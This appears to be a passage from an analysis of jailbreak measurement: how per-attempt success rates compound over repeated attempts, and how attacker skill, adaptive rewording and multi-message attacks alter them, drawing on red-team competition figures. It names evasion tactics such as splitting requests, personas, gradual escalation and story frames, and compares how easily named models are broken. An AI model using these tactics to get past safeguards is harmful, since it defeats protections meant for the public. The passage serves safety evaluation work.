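The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects where the right answer depends heavily on context. That makes the judging more reliable, but it excludes many of the cases where a novelist's reasons for asking matter most. Counting refusals could also undervalue a safe alternative. If the shop's assistant writes the scene with an invented code, it has done nothing wrong even though it hasn't refused.

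### What happens after fifty attempts

A 1.4% chance per attempt sounds small, but over 50 independent attempts it grows to

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 51%

The table applies the same calculation to Gray Swan's three chemical-weapons scores.

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 99% |
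| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Researchers sometimes report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds as if it were the strength of an attack. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* describes an experiment in which plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, reached a success rate of 83% on a small Llama 2 model. The experiment sampled 50 highly random replies to each request and kept the one that best served the attacker. If the samples were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance per sample was only about 3.5%.

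Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some attackers and requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose one attacker in ten has a 14% chance on each attempt and the rest have none. The average is still 1.4%, but after 50 attempts only about 10% of attackers will have succeeded, instead of 51%, because nearly all the skilled attackers succeed and the others never do. When each attacker has a fixed chance of success, differences between attackers always make the simple formula overestimate the average attacker's chance of succeeding within a given number of repeated attempts.

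Such differences appear to be large in Gray Swan's public competitions. In one set of figures, 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts and broke a model 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. All the breaks came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, who averaged 133 each. If everyone had made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, with the same 2.8% chance each time, nearly everyone would have succeeded at least once. Some participants may have given up after a few messages, so the figures don't separate skill from persistence.

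Attackers can improve their chances by learning from refusals. Cisco describes attackers who reword a refused request, split it into parts, adopt personas and escalate gradually. If the chance of success starts at 1.4% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every failure, the chance of at least one success within 50 attempts is about 86%. A story frame suits this kind of learning because the user may be able to work out from a refusal which part of the scene caused it.

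Earlier messages can also change how the model responds to later ones. Conley and Chang found that spreading attacks over several messages raised the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.4% compared with single messages, but lowered it by 34.7 points against Amazon's Nova Lite. Extra independent attempts can't lower an attacker's chance of success, so a formula based only on single-message rates can't predict both results. In the same tests, turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks by 44.8 points. This is one of the largest protective effects of reasoning in any on-and-off comparison, though it comes from a single model.

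*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) can capture these changes because it tracks how far a model complies in each round, rather than scoring the whole conversation as a single pass or fail. This can distinguish a model that suddenly complies from one that complies a little more each round, even if both end with the same harmful answer.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so safety depends heavily on the least secure of the capable models within reach. Based on Gray Swan's figures, and assuming attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra but only 12 against Gemini 4 Neon.
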